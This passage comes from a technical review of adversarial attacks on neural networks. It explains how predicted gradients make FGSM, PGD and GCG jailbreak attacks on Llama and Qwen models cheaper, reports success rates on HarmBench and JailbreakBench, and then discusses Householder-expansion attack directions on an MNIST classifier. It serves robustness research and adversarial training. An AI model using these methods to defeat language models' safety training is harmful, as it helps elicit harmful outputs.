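If targets vary, the fitted predictor approximates the average gradient over all the targets that occur with a given hidden state. Jaderberg and colleagues described the same effect in synthetic gradients predicted without the label. For example, a classifier with two outputs might have gradient g towards the first and −g towards the second. If both targets are equally common for some hidden state, the average is zero and the prediction is useless. If the first is the target 90% of the time, the average is 0.9g − 0.1g = 0.8g,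 so the predicted signs are all correct for 90% of the attacks and all wrong for the other 10%.

Varied targets can work if the prompt largely determines the target and new prompts and targets come from the same distribution as the training pairs. Ciosek and colleagues limit their claims to this case. An attacker who switches to a new target has to fit a new predictor.

Giving a linear predictor the target as an extra input would help only partly, because each target would add a fixed vector to the predicted gradient, whereas in the example the whole gradient has to change sign. The 2025 training method of Ciosek and colleagues avoids this problem by multiplying the activations by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Computing those probabilities takes a full forward pass, so an attack that used them could not exit early.

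Later words in the prompt cause a similar problem. In the Llama and Qwen models that the researchers attacked, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, but its gradient also depends on the ones after it. Two prompts that begin "Write a letter" have identical hidden states for those words. The predictor for embedding attacks handles each position separately, so its first step moves those words in the same direction in both prompts, even if the rest of the prompts differ.

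### The Gaussian argument

Ciosek and colleagues justify the linear map with a property of Gaussian variables. Let H be the hidden state and G the gradient, and treat both as random vectors. They are jointly Gaussian if every weighted sum of their coordinates has a normal distribution. In that case, the average gradient among all cases with the same hidden state is

E[G|H] = μ_G + Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ (H − μ_H)

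Here μ_H and μ_G are the means, Σ_HH contains the covariances between hidden coordinates, and Σ_GH contains those between gradient and hidden coordinates. The formula is AH + b, with A = Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹. No other function of H, linear or not, has a smaller mean squared error.

Suppose H and G are single numbers with Var H = 4, Var G = 1 and a covariance of 1. The slope for predicting G from H is 1/4 = 0.25, so when H is 2 above its mean, the predicted gradient is 0.5 above the mean gradient. The predictions have a variance of 0.25² × 4 = 0.25, which leaves 75% of the gradient's variance unexplained.

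An attack can do better than one would expect from that figure, because FGSM uses only the gradient's sign. With the correlation of 0.5 in this example, and if both means are zero, the prediction has the right sign two thirds of the time, and more often when the gradient is large. Over many coordinates of this kind, the sign agreement weighted by gradient size is about 0.75, so the step keeps half of the first-order gain (2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5).

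### Very wide networks

Hidden states and gradients are jointly Gaussian in the limit of very wide networks. Each unit in a randomly initialised network sums many random contributions, and the sum approaches a normal distribution as the number of contributions grows. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, prove that in this limit each output of a fully connected network becomes a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A derivative is a limit of differences between such values, so if the process is smooth enough, its values and derivatives are jointly Gaussian too.

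Training could destroy this property, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) shows why it doesn't in the limit. To compute the kernel for two inputs, take the derivative of the output with respect to each weight at both inputs, multiply the two derivatives, and add up the products over all weights. The result measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other. Jacot and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide networks the kernel doesn't depend on the random initial weights and stays constant during training. With squared-error loss, the trained function is then

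f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(y − f₀(X))

where f₀ is the initial random function, X and y are the training inputs and labels, and Q depends only on the kernel and the training time. Since f is f₀ put through a fixed linear operation plus a fixed term, it remains Gaussian. The conditional-mean formula therefore holds after training if H is the network's final output and G is the gradient of a fixed weighted sum of its coordinates.

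*Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) extended the kernel's limit at random initialisation to any architecture, including transformers, and *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) deals with the limit during training. Real networks have finite width, however, and Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard describe the NTK as only a rough first-order approximation for practical networks. Language models also train on cross-entropy rather than squared error. The attack departs from the theory too, because it uses a middle layer and gradients scaled to unit length, which don't have a Gaussian distribution.

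### One formula for every input

The means and covariances in the Gaussian formula can differ between inputs, and so can A and b, but an attacker needs a single A and b for all inputs. Ciosek and colleagues prove a stationarity lemma that gives such an A and b for one special kind of network.

The first layer of this network holds many pairs of random Gaussian numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that depends linearly on the input. Shifting the input rotates each pair by a further fixed angle. Rotating a pair of independent standard Gaussian numbers doesn't change its distribution, so the shift doesn't change the distribution of the values that the rest of the network receives. H and G therefore have the same joint distribution at every input, so the same A and b can be used for all inputs.

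The lemma requires the weights of the later layers to be independent of the random numbers in the first layer. This holds at initialisation, but training adjusts the weights to fit particular data. Ciosek and colleagues acknowledge that stationarity at initialisation doesn't guarantee constant coefficients after training.

Stationarity also removes much of the information that a predictor needs. If a random function X(t) has constant variance, then

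Cov(X, X′) = ½ · d/dt Var(X) = 0

When a stationary output and its slope at the same point are jointly Gaussian, their zero covariance makes them independent. A single output value therefore gives no information about the slope there, and the best predictor of the slope is constant. Cheng (2023) uses this step in a proof in *On local maxima of smooth Gaussian nonstationary processes and stationary planar fields*. *Slepian models for Gaussian Random Landscapes* (2019) gives the corresponding result for functions of several variables.

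If a network has several outputs, they are independent of one another at initialisation in the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues, so the covariance between one output's value and another's slope is also zero. Combining the two assumptions gives A = 0 and b = 0 for an untrained network, so the best prediction of the gradient is zero. After training, the variance across random initialisations is no longer the same at every input, because the networks' outputs differ less near the training data. H then carries some information about G, but the coefficients generally change from input to input, which the lemma was meant to prevent.

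Networks with related outputs avoid this problem, and Ciosek and colleagues give an example in which the gradient can be predicted exactly. In its simplest form, the example is a network with one input x and the outputs cos x and sin x, whose derivatives are −sin x and cos x. If the outputs are 0.6 and 0.8, the derivatives must be −0.8 and 0.6. The same linear map from outputs to derivatives works for every x, and a version of it still works after training mixes the two outputs, as long as the mixing is reversible. A language model has no such simple relation between its hidden states and its gradients.

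### One trained network

The averages in the Gaussian argument are over random networks. If many networks are randomly initialised and trained, E[G|H] for a fixed prompt is the average gradient among those that give the prompt the hidden state H. An attacker has one trained network and many prompts, so they need an average over prompts instead. Even if the gradient and hidden state are jointly Gaussian across networks, they may not be jointly Gaussian across prompts in a single network.

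A weaker result does cover the attacker's case. Compute the means and covariances over prompts in the one network, and set

A = Cov(G, H) Cov(H, H)⁻¹, b = E[G] − A · E[H]

These values of A and b give the smallest mean squared error of any affine predictor, meaning a linear map plus a constant. The resulting errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated with every hidden coordinate, so changing A or b can only increase the squared error. The result holds whenever the variances are finite and Cov(H, H) is invertible, so it covers middle layers and unit-length gradients, which the Gaussian argument doesn't.

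This standard justification for linear regression does not bound the error. Suppose H is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and G = H². A nonlinear predictor can compute G exactly from H, but the covariance of H and G is zero, so the best affine predictor always returns 2/3. The ridge fit only approximates the best affine predictor, because it uses a limited number of prompts and a penalty. It also minimises squared error, whereas the strength of an FGSM step depends on the signs, especially those of the largest gradient coordinates. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a linear fit is good enough to attack a real language model.

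## How do predicted gradients compare with exact ones?

Attacks that predict the gradient run many times faster than attacks that compute it, but they succeed less often in most published comparisons. Ciosek and colleagues tested gradient prediction (GPR) on Llama-2-7B (released in 2023), Qwen2.5-3B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025), three open language models with different levels of built-in protection. The largest has about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

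The prompts came from two public collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and an automatic judge classified each response as harmful or not. For each model, the researchers removed the prompts that produced harmful responses without an attack, which left about 300 HarmBench prompts. Unless stated otherwise, the attacks perturbed the prompts' embedding vectors.

### Results on HarmBench

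On Qwen3-4B, replacing the exact gradient in FGSM with a predicted one reduced the attack success rate from 12.6% to 6.8% but raised the number of examples attacked per second from 5.1 to 60.5. The number of successful attacks per second, which is the product of the two, rose from 0.65 to 4.11, the 532% increase reported in the paper's abstract.

| Model | Attack | ASR, exact | ASR, predicted | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
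|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | FGSM | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | PGD-10 | 35.6% | 3.9% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | FGSM | 24.5% | 11.6% | about 1.5 | 8.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | PGD-10 | 72.1% | 18.7% | about 0.45 | 1.43 |
| Llama-2-7B | FGSM | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | PGD-10 | 49.3% | 15.4% | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The headline figure is the best of the three FGSM results, a 5.5-fold increase in throughput on Qwen2.5-3B. The increase on Llama-2-7B was 5.3-fold. For PGD-10, throughput increased between 1.4-fold and about 3-fold. FGM on Llama-2-7B also had only a 1.4-fold increase, because its ASR fell from 10.0% to 2.1%. Predicted RS-FGSM had a higher ASR than predicted FGSM on every model, but the difference was 1 to 2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

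These ratios are based on few successes. On Qwen3-4B, predicted FGSM succeeded on about 21 prompts and exact FGSM on about 39. The 95% interval for the predicted attack's throughput is 2.5 to 5.9 successes per second.

Exact FGSM might also have reached a higher ASR with a perturbation budget tuned for exact gradients. The researchers chose the budget that gave the predicted attack its highest throughput on separate prompts, then used the same budget for exact FGSM.

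Throughput is a useful measure only if the attacker has plenty of prompts. On the 294 HarmBench prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, predicted FGSM takes 4 seconds and succeeds on about 34, while exact PGD-10 takes about 8 minutes and succeeds on about 212. An attacker with only those prompts can't use the time saved to get more successes from predicted FGSM, because running it again produces the same perturbations.

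The timings cover only generating the perturbation. To learn whether an attack worked, someone also has to run the model on the perturbed prompt and judge the response, which gives

successes per second = ASR / (generation time + checking time)

For Qwen3-4B, generating an adversarial example takes 0.196 seconds with an exact gradient and 0.017 seconds with a predicted one. If checking each example takes more than about 0.2 seconds, exact FGSM finds more successful attacks per second than predicted FGSM. The threshold is about 0.1 seconds for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.5 seconds for Llama-2-7B. If checking requires the model to write a long response, it takes several seconds for a single prompt, though processing many prompts together reduces the time for each. The published gains therefore apply best to uses that don't check every example, such as adversarial training.

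### Where the speed comes from

Predicted FGSM attacked about 12 times as many examples per second as exact FGSM on the two Qwen models, and 6.4 times as many on Llama-2-7B. Ciosek and colleagues don't report how much of this speedup comes from skipping the backward pass and how much from the early exit, so the split below is an estimate from operation counts.

In both Qwen models, the earliest exit tested comes after a quarter of the layers, so exiting early can explain a factor of about 4 at most in the observed 12-fold speedup. That leaves a factor of at least 3 for skipping the backward pass and the work that goes with it. Skipping the backward pass should save a factor of 2, or 3 if the software also computed the weight gradients, which would account for the full speedup. Alternatively, the extra saving could come from not storing activations or not computing the output layer, which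 an early exit skips.

If unneeded weight gradients are the reason, code that skips them would make exact FGSM up to 1.5 times as fast. At that speed, the gain in successful-attack throughput on Qwen3-4B would shrink from 6.3 to about 4.2 times. Exact FGSM still couldn't exit early, because the target's logit comes from the last layer.

### Why extra steps help so little

With exact gradients, going from one step to ten roughly tripled the ASR on all three models. With predicted gradients it raised the ASR on Qwen2.5-3B, left it unchanged on Llama-2-7B and lowered it on Qwen3-4B. The results for Qwen2.5-3B by number of steps were:

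| Steps | ASR, exact | ASR, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (FGSM) | 24.5% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 31.0% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 59.9% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 18.7% |

Ciosek and colleagues suggest that errors compound from step to step. One way this could happen is that the predictor repeats its mistakes. If the predicted signs are the same at every step, ten small steps push each coordinate in the same direction until it reaches the edge of the budget, where a single FGSM step would have put it. The attack then takes ten times the computation to produce the same perturbation. Independent errors would do less harm, since a sign that was wrong at one step would often be right at the next. But a small step changes the hidden state only slightly, and a fixed linear map makes similar errors on similar hidden states.

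The predictor may also get worse as the attack goes on. The researchers fitted it partly on perturbed prompts, but they had used exact gradients to perturb them. Predicted steps lead to different points, where the linear fit may be less accurate, so the next step may be even worse. Exact PGD computes the correct gradient at every point, so it can recover from a poor step.

### Results on JailbreakBench

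Attacks using predicted gradients did much worse on JailbreakBench, where the researchers tested 50 prompts per model. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) with exact gradients, then with predicted ones.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6% / 0% | 22% / 4% | 6% / 0% |
| FGM | 0% / 0% | 8% / 22% | 0% / 0% |
| PGD-10 | 30% / 0% | 60% / 16% | 26% / 0% |

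On Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B, all six predicted attacks (the three in the table plus RS-FGSM, PGD-2 and PGD-5) failed on every prompt. The paper reports an interval of 0% to 0% for these results, which is too narrow because it comes from resampling the observed outcomes, and resampling 50 failures always gives 50 failures. An attack with a true success rate of 6% would still fail on all 50 prompts about one time in twenty. Exact FGSM succeeded on only three prompts, so the one-step comparisons on these two models are weak evidence. The PGD-10 results are much clearer, because exact PGD-10 succeeded on 15 prompts for one model and 13 for the other.

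By contrast, FGM on Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 11 times with the predicted gradient and 4 times with the exact one. The intervals are wide, at 12% to 34% for the predicted gradient and 2% to 16% for the exact one, so the difference could be partly chance.

A predicted gradient might also do better than an exact one. In exact FGM, tokens with large gradients use up most of the ℓ2 budget. The predictor learns from gradients scaled to unit length for each token, so it spreads the budget more evenly than exact FGM, unless the exact version also rescales each token. A predicted gradient also averages over many prompts and over points some distance from the original, so its direction might stay useful over a longer step than that of an exact gradient, which describes only the immediate neighbourhood.

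### How much of the gain a predicted gradient keeps

Ciosek and colleagues measured how closely the predicted gradients for FGM matched the exact ones on Qwen2.5-3B. The average cosine similarity was between 0.33 and 0.43, and the predicted sign was right for 59% to 65% of coordinates, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. But many of the wrong signs are probably on coordinates where the gradient is small, so they have little effect on the attack.

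Suppose that the exact and predicted values at each coordinate are a pair of jointly Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation c. Over many coordinates, c is then close to the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and the expected sign agreement is

p = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

*G-Net* (2025) proves this relation geometrically. If u and v are unit vectors separated by an angle α with cos α = c, and z is a random Gaussian vector, then the inner products u·z and v·z have correlation c. Their signs depend only on the direction of z's projection onto the plane of u and v, which is uniformly distributed. The signs differ when this direction falls in either of two wedges of angle α, out of a full turn of 2π, so they agree with probability 1 − α/π. Since α = π/2 − arcsin(c), this equals the formula above.

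The relation is known as Grothendieck's identity or Sheppard's formula. *Nodal Count for Orthogonally Invariant Ensembles* (2025) gives its series, which in terms of p is

2p − 1 = (2/π)(c + c³/6 + 3c⁵/40 + …)

For small c, 2p − 1 is about 0.64c. At c = 0.4, the formula gives p = 0.63, so 2p − 1 is 0.26. If all gradient coordinates were the same size, a sign step with this agreement would keep 26% of the first-order gain.

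With Gaussian coordinates it keeps 40%. To see why, scale the predicted gradient so that its coordinates have the same variance as the exact ones, which changes no signs. Each exact coordinate then has the form

g = cĝ + √(1 − c²) · z

where ĝ is the predicted value and z is independent of ĝ, with mean zero and the same variance. Multiplying by the predicted sign gives that coordinate's contribution to the gain, per unit of budget:

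sign(ĝ) · g = c|ĝ| + √(1 − c²) · sign(ĝ) · z

The last term averages to zero, so the average contribution is c times the average of |ĝ|. The average of |ĝ| equals the average of |g|, which is the first-order gain per coordinate from an exact FGSM step. The predicted step therefore keeps a fraction c of that gain. *Sign-Full Random Projections* (2018) derives the same average by integration, as √(2/π) · c for variables with variance 1. An FGM step also keeps a fraction c, whatever the distribution of the coordinates.

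The arcsine formula assumes that gradients are Gaussian. Real gradients may not be, but the formula's predictions were within two percentage points of the measured sign agreement in all four tests that Ciosek and colleagues report.

| Test prompts | Prompts used to fit the predictor | Cosine similarity | Sign agreement, measured | Sign agreement, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench | 0.43 | 64.5% | 64.1% |
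| JailbreakBench | HarmBench | 0.37 | 61.3% | 62.1% |
| HarmBench | HarmBench | 0.39 | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| HarmBench | JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 59.4% | 60.7% |

In three of the four tests, the measured sign agreement was slightly below the formula's value. This would happen if a few unusually large coordinates had the right sign, since they raise the cosine similarity but add little to the count of correct signs.

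Sign agreement alone is a poor measure of a step's strength. Suppose 65% of the signs are right and the gradient's coordinates are Gaussian. If the errors are independent of coordinate size, the step keeps 30% of the first-order gain. If the predicted and exact gradients are jointly Gaussian, it keeps 45%. If the largest 30% of coordinates all have the right sign and the rest are coin flips, as in the experiment by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, it keeps 58%.

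Predicted gradients keep about twice as much of the gain from exact ones as the noisy steps Ilyas and colleagues used to fool more than 60% of ImageNet images. Yet predicted FGSM failed on at least 84% of prompts for every language model. On an ordinary image classifier, exact FGSM produces more gain than it needs, so an attack can lose some and still succeed. On these language models, even exact FGSM failed on at least three quarters of the prompts, so an attack can afford to lose much less.

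### Better predictions don't always make better attacks

A more accurate predictor does not always make a stronger attack, so the first-order gain alone does not determine success. Ciosek and colleagues tested whether a predictor fitted on one benchmark works on another. On HarmBench, FGM had an ASR of 12.6% with a predictor fitted on HarmBench prompts and 20.7% with one fitted on JailbreakBench, even though the JailbreakBench predictor had lower cosine similarity and sign agreement. Exact FGM had an ASR of only 6.1%. On JailbreakBench, the predictor fitted on JailbreakBench was both more accurate and more successful.

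The predictor that kept about a third of the first-order gain on HarmBench succeeded more than three times as often as the exact gradient. This may be because the linear approximation fails over the length of an FGM step. Another possible reason is that the attack raises the logit of a chosen target, while the judge classifies the whole response as harmful or not, so a step that helps with one may not help with the other.

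How the researchers fitted the predictor also seems to matter a great deal. Predicted FGM on Qwen2.5-3B had an ASR of 3.4% in the main HarmBench comparison and 12.6% in the transfer experiment. Exact FGM scored 6.1% both times, so the difference probably comes from the predictor. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers found a noisy relationship between cosine similarity and ASR, so they tuned the method by successful-attack throughput rather than cosine similarity.

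They also tried mixing the two gradients. At each FGSM step, they used

(1 − a) · predicted gradient + a · exact gradient

for seven values of a from 0 to 1, with all other settings fixed. On JailbreakBench with Llama-2-7B, the ASR was 0% with only the predicted gradient, 6% at a = 0.1, and also 6% with only the exact gradient. This suggests that a small correction can restore a failed attack, but the evidence is thin, because 6% is three prompts out of 50. On Qwen2.5-3B, the ASR depended more on the mix.

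The correction at a = 0.1 may not be small, either, because the influence of each gradient depends on its length, as Ciosek and colleagues point out. Suppose the predicted and exact gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.4. If they have equal length, a mix with a = 0.1 has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the exact gradient. If the exact gradient is ten times as long, the similarity is 0.86. Mixing also requires the backward pass that the method is supposed to avoid, so it is useful only for diagnosis.

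### When fitting the predictor pays off

Fitting a predictor takes time that the attacker has to recover later. If fitting takes T seconds and one attack takes t_exact seconds with an exact gradient and t_GPR with a predicted one, the two methods take the same total time after

N = T / (t_exact − t_GPR)

examples. In the FGM experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, fitting took between 159 and 260 seconds. An exact attack on a JailbreakBench prompt took about 0.138 seconds and a predicted one about 0.014, a saving of 0.124 seconds per prompt. Dividing 159 by 0.124 gives a break-even point of about 1,280 examples. Across the four combinations of fitting and test prompts, the break-even point was between 1,280 and 2,113.

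HarmBench has only 320 test prompts, so a single run through it never saves as much time as fitting the predictor takes. Exact FGM processes the 294 prompts used for Qwen2.5-3B in about 40 seconds, whereas fitting the HarmBench predictor alone takes 260 seconds.

The formula compares equal numbers of attempts, so it ignores differences in ASR. If a predictor for FGSM on Qwen3-4B also took 260 seconds to fit, the predicted attack would catch up with the exact one after about 200 successes, since it achieves 4.11 successes per second and the exact attack achieves 0.65. At the predicted attack's ASR of 6.8%, that would take about 3,000 prompts.

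The fitting time also excludes the search for good predictor settings. Ciosek and colleagues compared up to 156 combinations of exit layer and training options, although many of these can reuse saved gradients. An attacker who needs a predictor for another model or target may have to repeat part of the search.

### Attacks on text

Ciosek and colleagues also compared exact and predicted gradients in GCG, the token-swapping attack. Predicted gradients gave about the same ASR as exact ones, with overlapping confidence intervals, and roughly doubled the number of successful attacks per second wherever the attack worked at all. The ASR falls less than in the embedding attacks because the gradient only helps to shortlist swaps. Testing the shortlisted swaps still takes many forward passes, so the speedup is much smaller than for FGSM.

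Attacks on embeddings can still give useful information about attacks on text. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt et al.) compared quick tests of language models with a simulated group of attacks that need much more computation, and found that embedding attacks based on gradient descent can predict how often the larger attacks succeed. A developer comparing models might therefore accept a low ASR if the quick attack ranks them correctly. On HarmBench, exact FGSM and exact PGD-10 both rank Qwen2.5-3B as the most vulnerable of the three models, followed by Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-4B. Predicted FGSM puts Llama-2-7B first, although its lead over Qwen2.5-3B is within the margin of error.

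## Can attack directions be read from the network's weights?

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) computes candidate attack directions from the network's weights and one forward pass, without fitting a linear map to exact gradients as gradient prediction does. On a classifier of handwritten digits, these directions worked better than random ones, but within the perturbation budget they fooled the network on only about 1% of images, compared with 28% for AutoAttack, the usual strong test of a defence.

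A network's weights may reveal attack directions because a weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. An attacker can find the direction that a single layer stretches most (its top right singular vector) without computing a gradient. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks whose layers are easy to compress tend to have a few highly sensitive directions, which attacks exploit. But in a deep network, the most sensitive directions of successive layers seldom align, and each input activates a different set of units. Johnson and Rim's method therefore treats all the layers together.

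### ReLUs as reflections

As long as no unit switches on or off, each ReLU layer multiplies its inputs by a fixed pattern of zeros and ones. The whole network is then affine, meaning it multiplies the input by one matrix and adds a constant. The constant comes from the layers' bias terms, which the formulas below omit.

Johnson and Rim describe the ReLU differently, following Rim, Suri and colleagues, in *A Stability Analysis of Neural Networks and Its Application* (2024). Let z be the vector of values that enter a ReLU layer, σz the vector that leaves it, and |z| the vector of absolute values. Then

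σz = ½(z + |z|)

Since z and |z| have the same length, a mirror reflection turns one into the other. A Householder reflection, the standard way to write this, is |z| = (I − 2vvᵀ)z, where v is a unit vector perpendicular to the mirror. Substituting it gives

σz = (I − vvᵀ)z, with v = (σz − z) / ‖σz − z‖

The vector σz − z is the correction that the ReLU adds to its input. Its entries are zero for active units and |zᵢ| for inactive ones. If z = (3, −1, −2), the correction is (0, 1, 2).

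A network with three weight matrices has two ReLU layers. Replacing both and multiplying out gives four terms:

W₃W₂W₁ − W₃W₂v₁v₁ᵀW₁ − W₃v₂v₂ᵀW₂W₁ + W₃v₂v₂ᵀW₂v₁v₁ᵀW₁

The term W₃W₂W₁ is the network with its ReLUs removed, and it is the same for every input. In each of the others, the input matters only through its inner product with W₁ᵀv₁ or W₁ᵀW₂ᵀv₂. A network with L weight matrices has 2^(L−1) terms but only L − 1 such input directions. Up to length, they are

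ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ … W_ℓᵀ(σz_ℓ − z_ℓ), for ℓ = 1, …, L − 1

This is the low-rank Householder expansion. Johnson and Rim hypothesize that small adversarial perturbations exploit the terms that change with the input, and so lie mostly in the space spanned by the vectors ψ_ℓ.

### One direction worked out

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output score, where a positive score means class A. The rows of W₁ are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, −1), and the score is h₁ − 4h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the first two hidden units after the ReLU. For the input x = (1, 2), z is (3, −1, −2), so only the first unit is active and the score is 3. The correction is (0, 1, 2), which gives

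ψ₁ = 1 · (1, −1) + 2 · (0, −1) = (1, −3)

The exact gradient of the score is (1, 1), so an attacker who wants to lower the score would move along (−1, −1). The cosine similarity between that direction and ψ₁ is 0.45, so a small step along ψ₁ lowers the score, to first order, by 45% as much as a step of the same length along (−1, −1).

Over a longer step, ψ₁ does better than the gradient. It switches on the second hidden unit, whose output weight of −4 brings the score to zero at a distance of 1.23, compared with 2.12 when moving against the exact gradient. If that output weight were +4, ψ₁ would still be (1, −3), because W₂ doesn't appear in its formula, but no step along it in either direction would bring the score to zero. In general, ψ_ℓ doesn't depend on the label or on any weight matrix after the ℓth.

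The expansion is also less accurate than it looks. Rim and colleagues hold each v fixed to get a linear approximation near the input, and describe it as accurate to first order. In the example, its slope is (−2.2, 2.6), but the true slope is (1, 1). The approximation gives the correct score of 3 at x but can be wrong nearby, because I − vvᵀ removes only one direction, while a ReLU layer with two inactive units removes two. The slopes are certain to agree only when a layer has at most one inactive unit, and real layers have hundreds or thousands. Rim and colleagues note that their approximation doesn't preserve the ReLU's pattern of zeros. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is especially sensitive along ψ_ℓ, so the case for these directions rests on experiments.

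### Results on tsunami forecasts and digits

Rim and colleagues first tried the expansion on a network that forecasts tsunami waves from ground-motion sensors. They perturbed one input by 0.5% of its length. A perturbation found with PGD changed the forecast by 36%. The part of that perturbation inside the Householder subspace, rescaled to the same length, changed the forecast by 34%, and the rest, rescaled the same way, changed it by at most 8%. A single direction from the subspace changed it by 29%.

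A forecasting network suits the method because any large change in the output counts as a success, so it matters little that the directions don't depend on the correct answer. This network also used a leaky ReLU, which halves negative values instead of setting them to zero, so the approximation distorts it less. The direction that caused the 29% change was a singular vector of the input-dependent part. Rim and colleagues say such vectors take a lot of computation to find, and Johnson and Rim instead use the vectors ψ_ℓ, which take less.

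They tested these on MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their classifier has two convolutional, two max-pooling and two dense layers, and classifies 99.48% of test images correctly. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small window, so they had to rewrite it with ReLUs, using max(a, b) = a + σ(b − a). This adds four ReLU layers to the original three, which gives seven directions in a 784-dimensional space.

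The rewritten network computes exactly the same function, but the directions depend on how one rewrites it. For max(3, 1), the version Johnson and Rim used turns the ReLU's correction into the vector (−5, 2) at the pooling layer's input. A shorter version they also give turns it into (−2, 2). The exact gradient is (1, 0) in both versions because a gradient depends only on the function.

The attack moves each image along each of the seven directions, forwards and backwards, and checks whether the label changes. The budget limits the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 0.1 times that of the image. Johnson and Rim tried six step sizes, from half to three times the budget.

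| Attack | Largest step, in multiples of the budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Householder directions, full-budget step only | 1 | 0.64% |
| Householder directions, all six step sizes | 3 | 7.79% |
| Random directions | 3 | 1.88% |
| PGD, 20 runs of 1,000 steps | 1 | 9.79% |
| AutoAttack | 1 | 28.01% |

The 7.79% is the exact sum of the success rates for the six step sizes. If each rate counts only images on which all smaller steps failed, the attack succeeded on 1.08% of images within the budget and 7.79% overall. If each rate counts every success at that step size, the sum counts some images more than once, so the true total is lower, though at least 3.03%. Either way, the success rate within the budget is about 1%.

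AutoAttack reaches 0.64% with a relative budget of 0.016 and 1.20% with 0.025, so the Householder directions need perturbations roughly four to six times as long for the same result. They also had a small advantage, because Johnson and Rim did not clip the perturbed images to legal pixel values. Testing seven directions with two signs and six step sizes takes 84 forward passes per image, about as much computation as 42 FGSM steps.

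### Removing the subspace

The directions look much better in a second test. Johnson and Rim took the perturbations that AutoAttack had found, removed the part lying in the seven-dimensional subspace, and checked whether the images still fooled the classifier. The success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%, whereas removing a random seven-dimensional subspace reduced it only to 25.42%.

So the subspace contains an important part of most successful perturbations, even though its seven basis vectors make poor attacks one at a time. An effective perturbation may be a particular combination of the seven, and finding that combination requires information about the label, which the vectors don't contain. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) found that iterative attacks produce perturbations closely aligned with the directions that the network's exact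 local matrix amplifies most, which suggests why directions of sensitivity and directions of attack overlap.

But a random subspace is a weak control. Random vectors look like noise, while the adversarial digits that Johnson and Rim show look smoothly smudged, as if in pencil. Projecting out seven smooth patterns chosen without reference to the network might also remove much of such a perturbation. The test also shortens each perturbation without rescaling it, so an example that had only just crossed the decision boundary could stop fooling the network for that reason alone.

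### Does the method avoid differentiation?

Johnson and Rim stress that they never differentiate with respect to the input. Their formula nevertheless has much in common with backpropagation. Let q be the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, and let Σ_ℓ be the pattern of zeros and ones at ReLU layer ℓ. Then

exact input gradient = W₁ᵀΣ₁W₂ᵀΣ₂ … Σ_(L−1)W_Lᵀq

Computing ψ_ℓ takes the same products with transposed weights, from layer ℓ down to layer 1, but starts from the ReLU's correction instead of q and omits the patterns Σ, as if every ReLU were open. For ψ₁ there are no ReLUs to omit, so it is the exact input gradient of −½‖σz₁ − z₁‖². Moving along ψ₁ is the fastest way to reduce the sum of the squared amounts by which the first layer's inactive units are below zero.

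Leaving out the patterns saves almost no operations, and computing all seven directions takes more work than computing one gradient. In a network with eight layers of equal size, ψ₁ takes one matrix product, ψ₂ takes two, and so on up to seven for ψ₇, for a total of 28, while a full backward pass takes eight. An attacker could save work by using only the early directions, since ψ₁ requires only the first layer of the forward pass, but Johnson and Rim don't report how well each direction works on its own.

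This method saves only a modest amount of memory compared with an efficient exact gradient. An attacker can compute ψ_ℓ as soon as the forward pass reaches layer ℓ, then discard that layer's values instead of storing them for a backward pass. But in the earlier 100-layer example, storing one bit per ReLU unit meant that the exact gradient needed only about twice the memory of a plain forward pass.

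The attack's weakness more likely comes from the missing label than from the open ReLUs. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran an ordinary forward pass and then a backward pass that skipped the ReLUs in the later layers. This method, which they called linear backpropagation, started from the loss gradient and so used the label. On the CIFAR-10 classifier VGG-19 with ε = 0.03, it raised the success rate of FGSM from 66.7% to 92.5%. Li, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical View of Linear Backpropagation and Its Convergence*, found a similar improvement for five-step I-FGSM on ResNet-50, from 67.0% to 90.2%. After 500 steps, attacks using either kind of gradient succeeded on every image. Both papers used different networks and images from Johnson and Rim's.

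An attack can also use the image's label along with the network's weights. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) use the exact affine function that a ReLU network computes within each region of input space. Finding the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches another class within one region is a quadratic program, which standard methods can solve. Their attack solves such problems in 400 or 500 regions per image, choosing regions near the best perturbation found so far. It was usually at least as strong as PGD and the other established attacks they tested. They call it gradient-free because it doesn't follow the gradient of a loss, but it repeatedly multiplies vectors by the network's local matrices and takes far more computation than FGSM.

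### Training with the output directions

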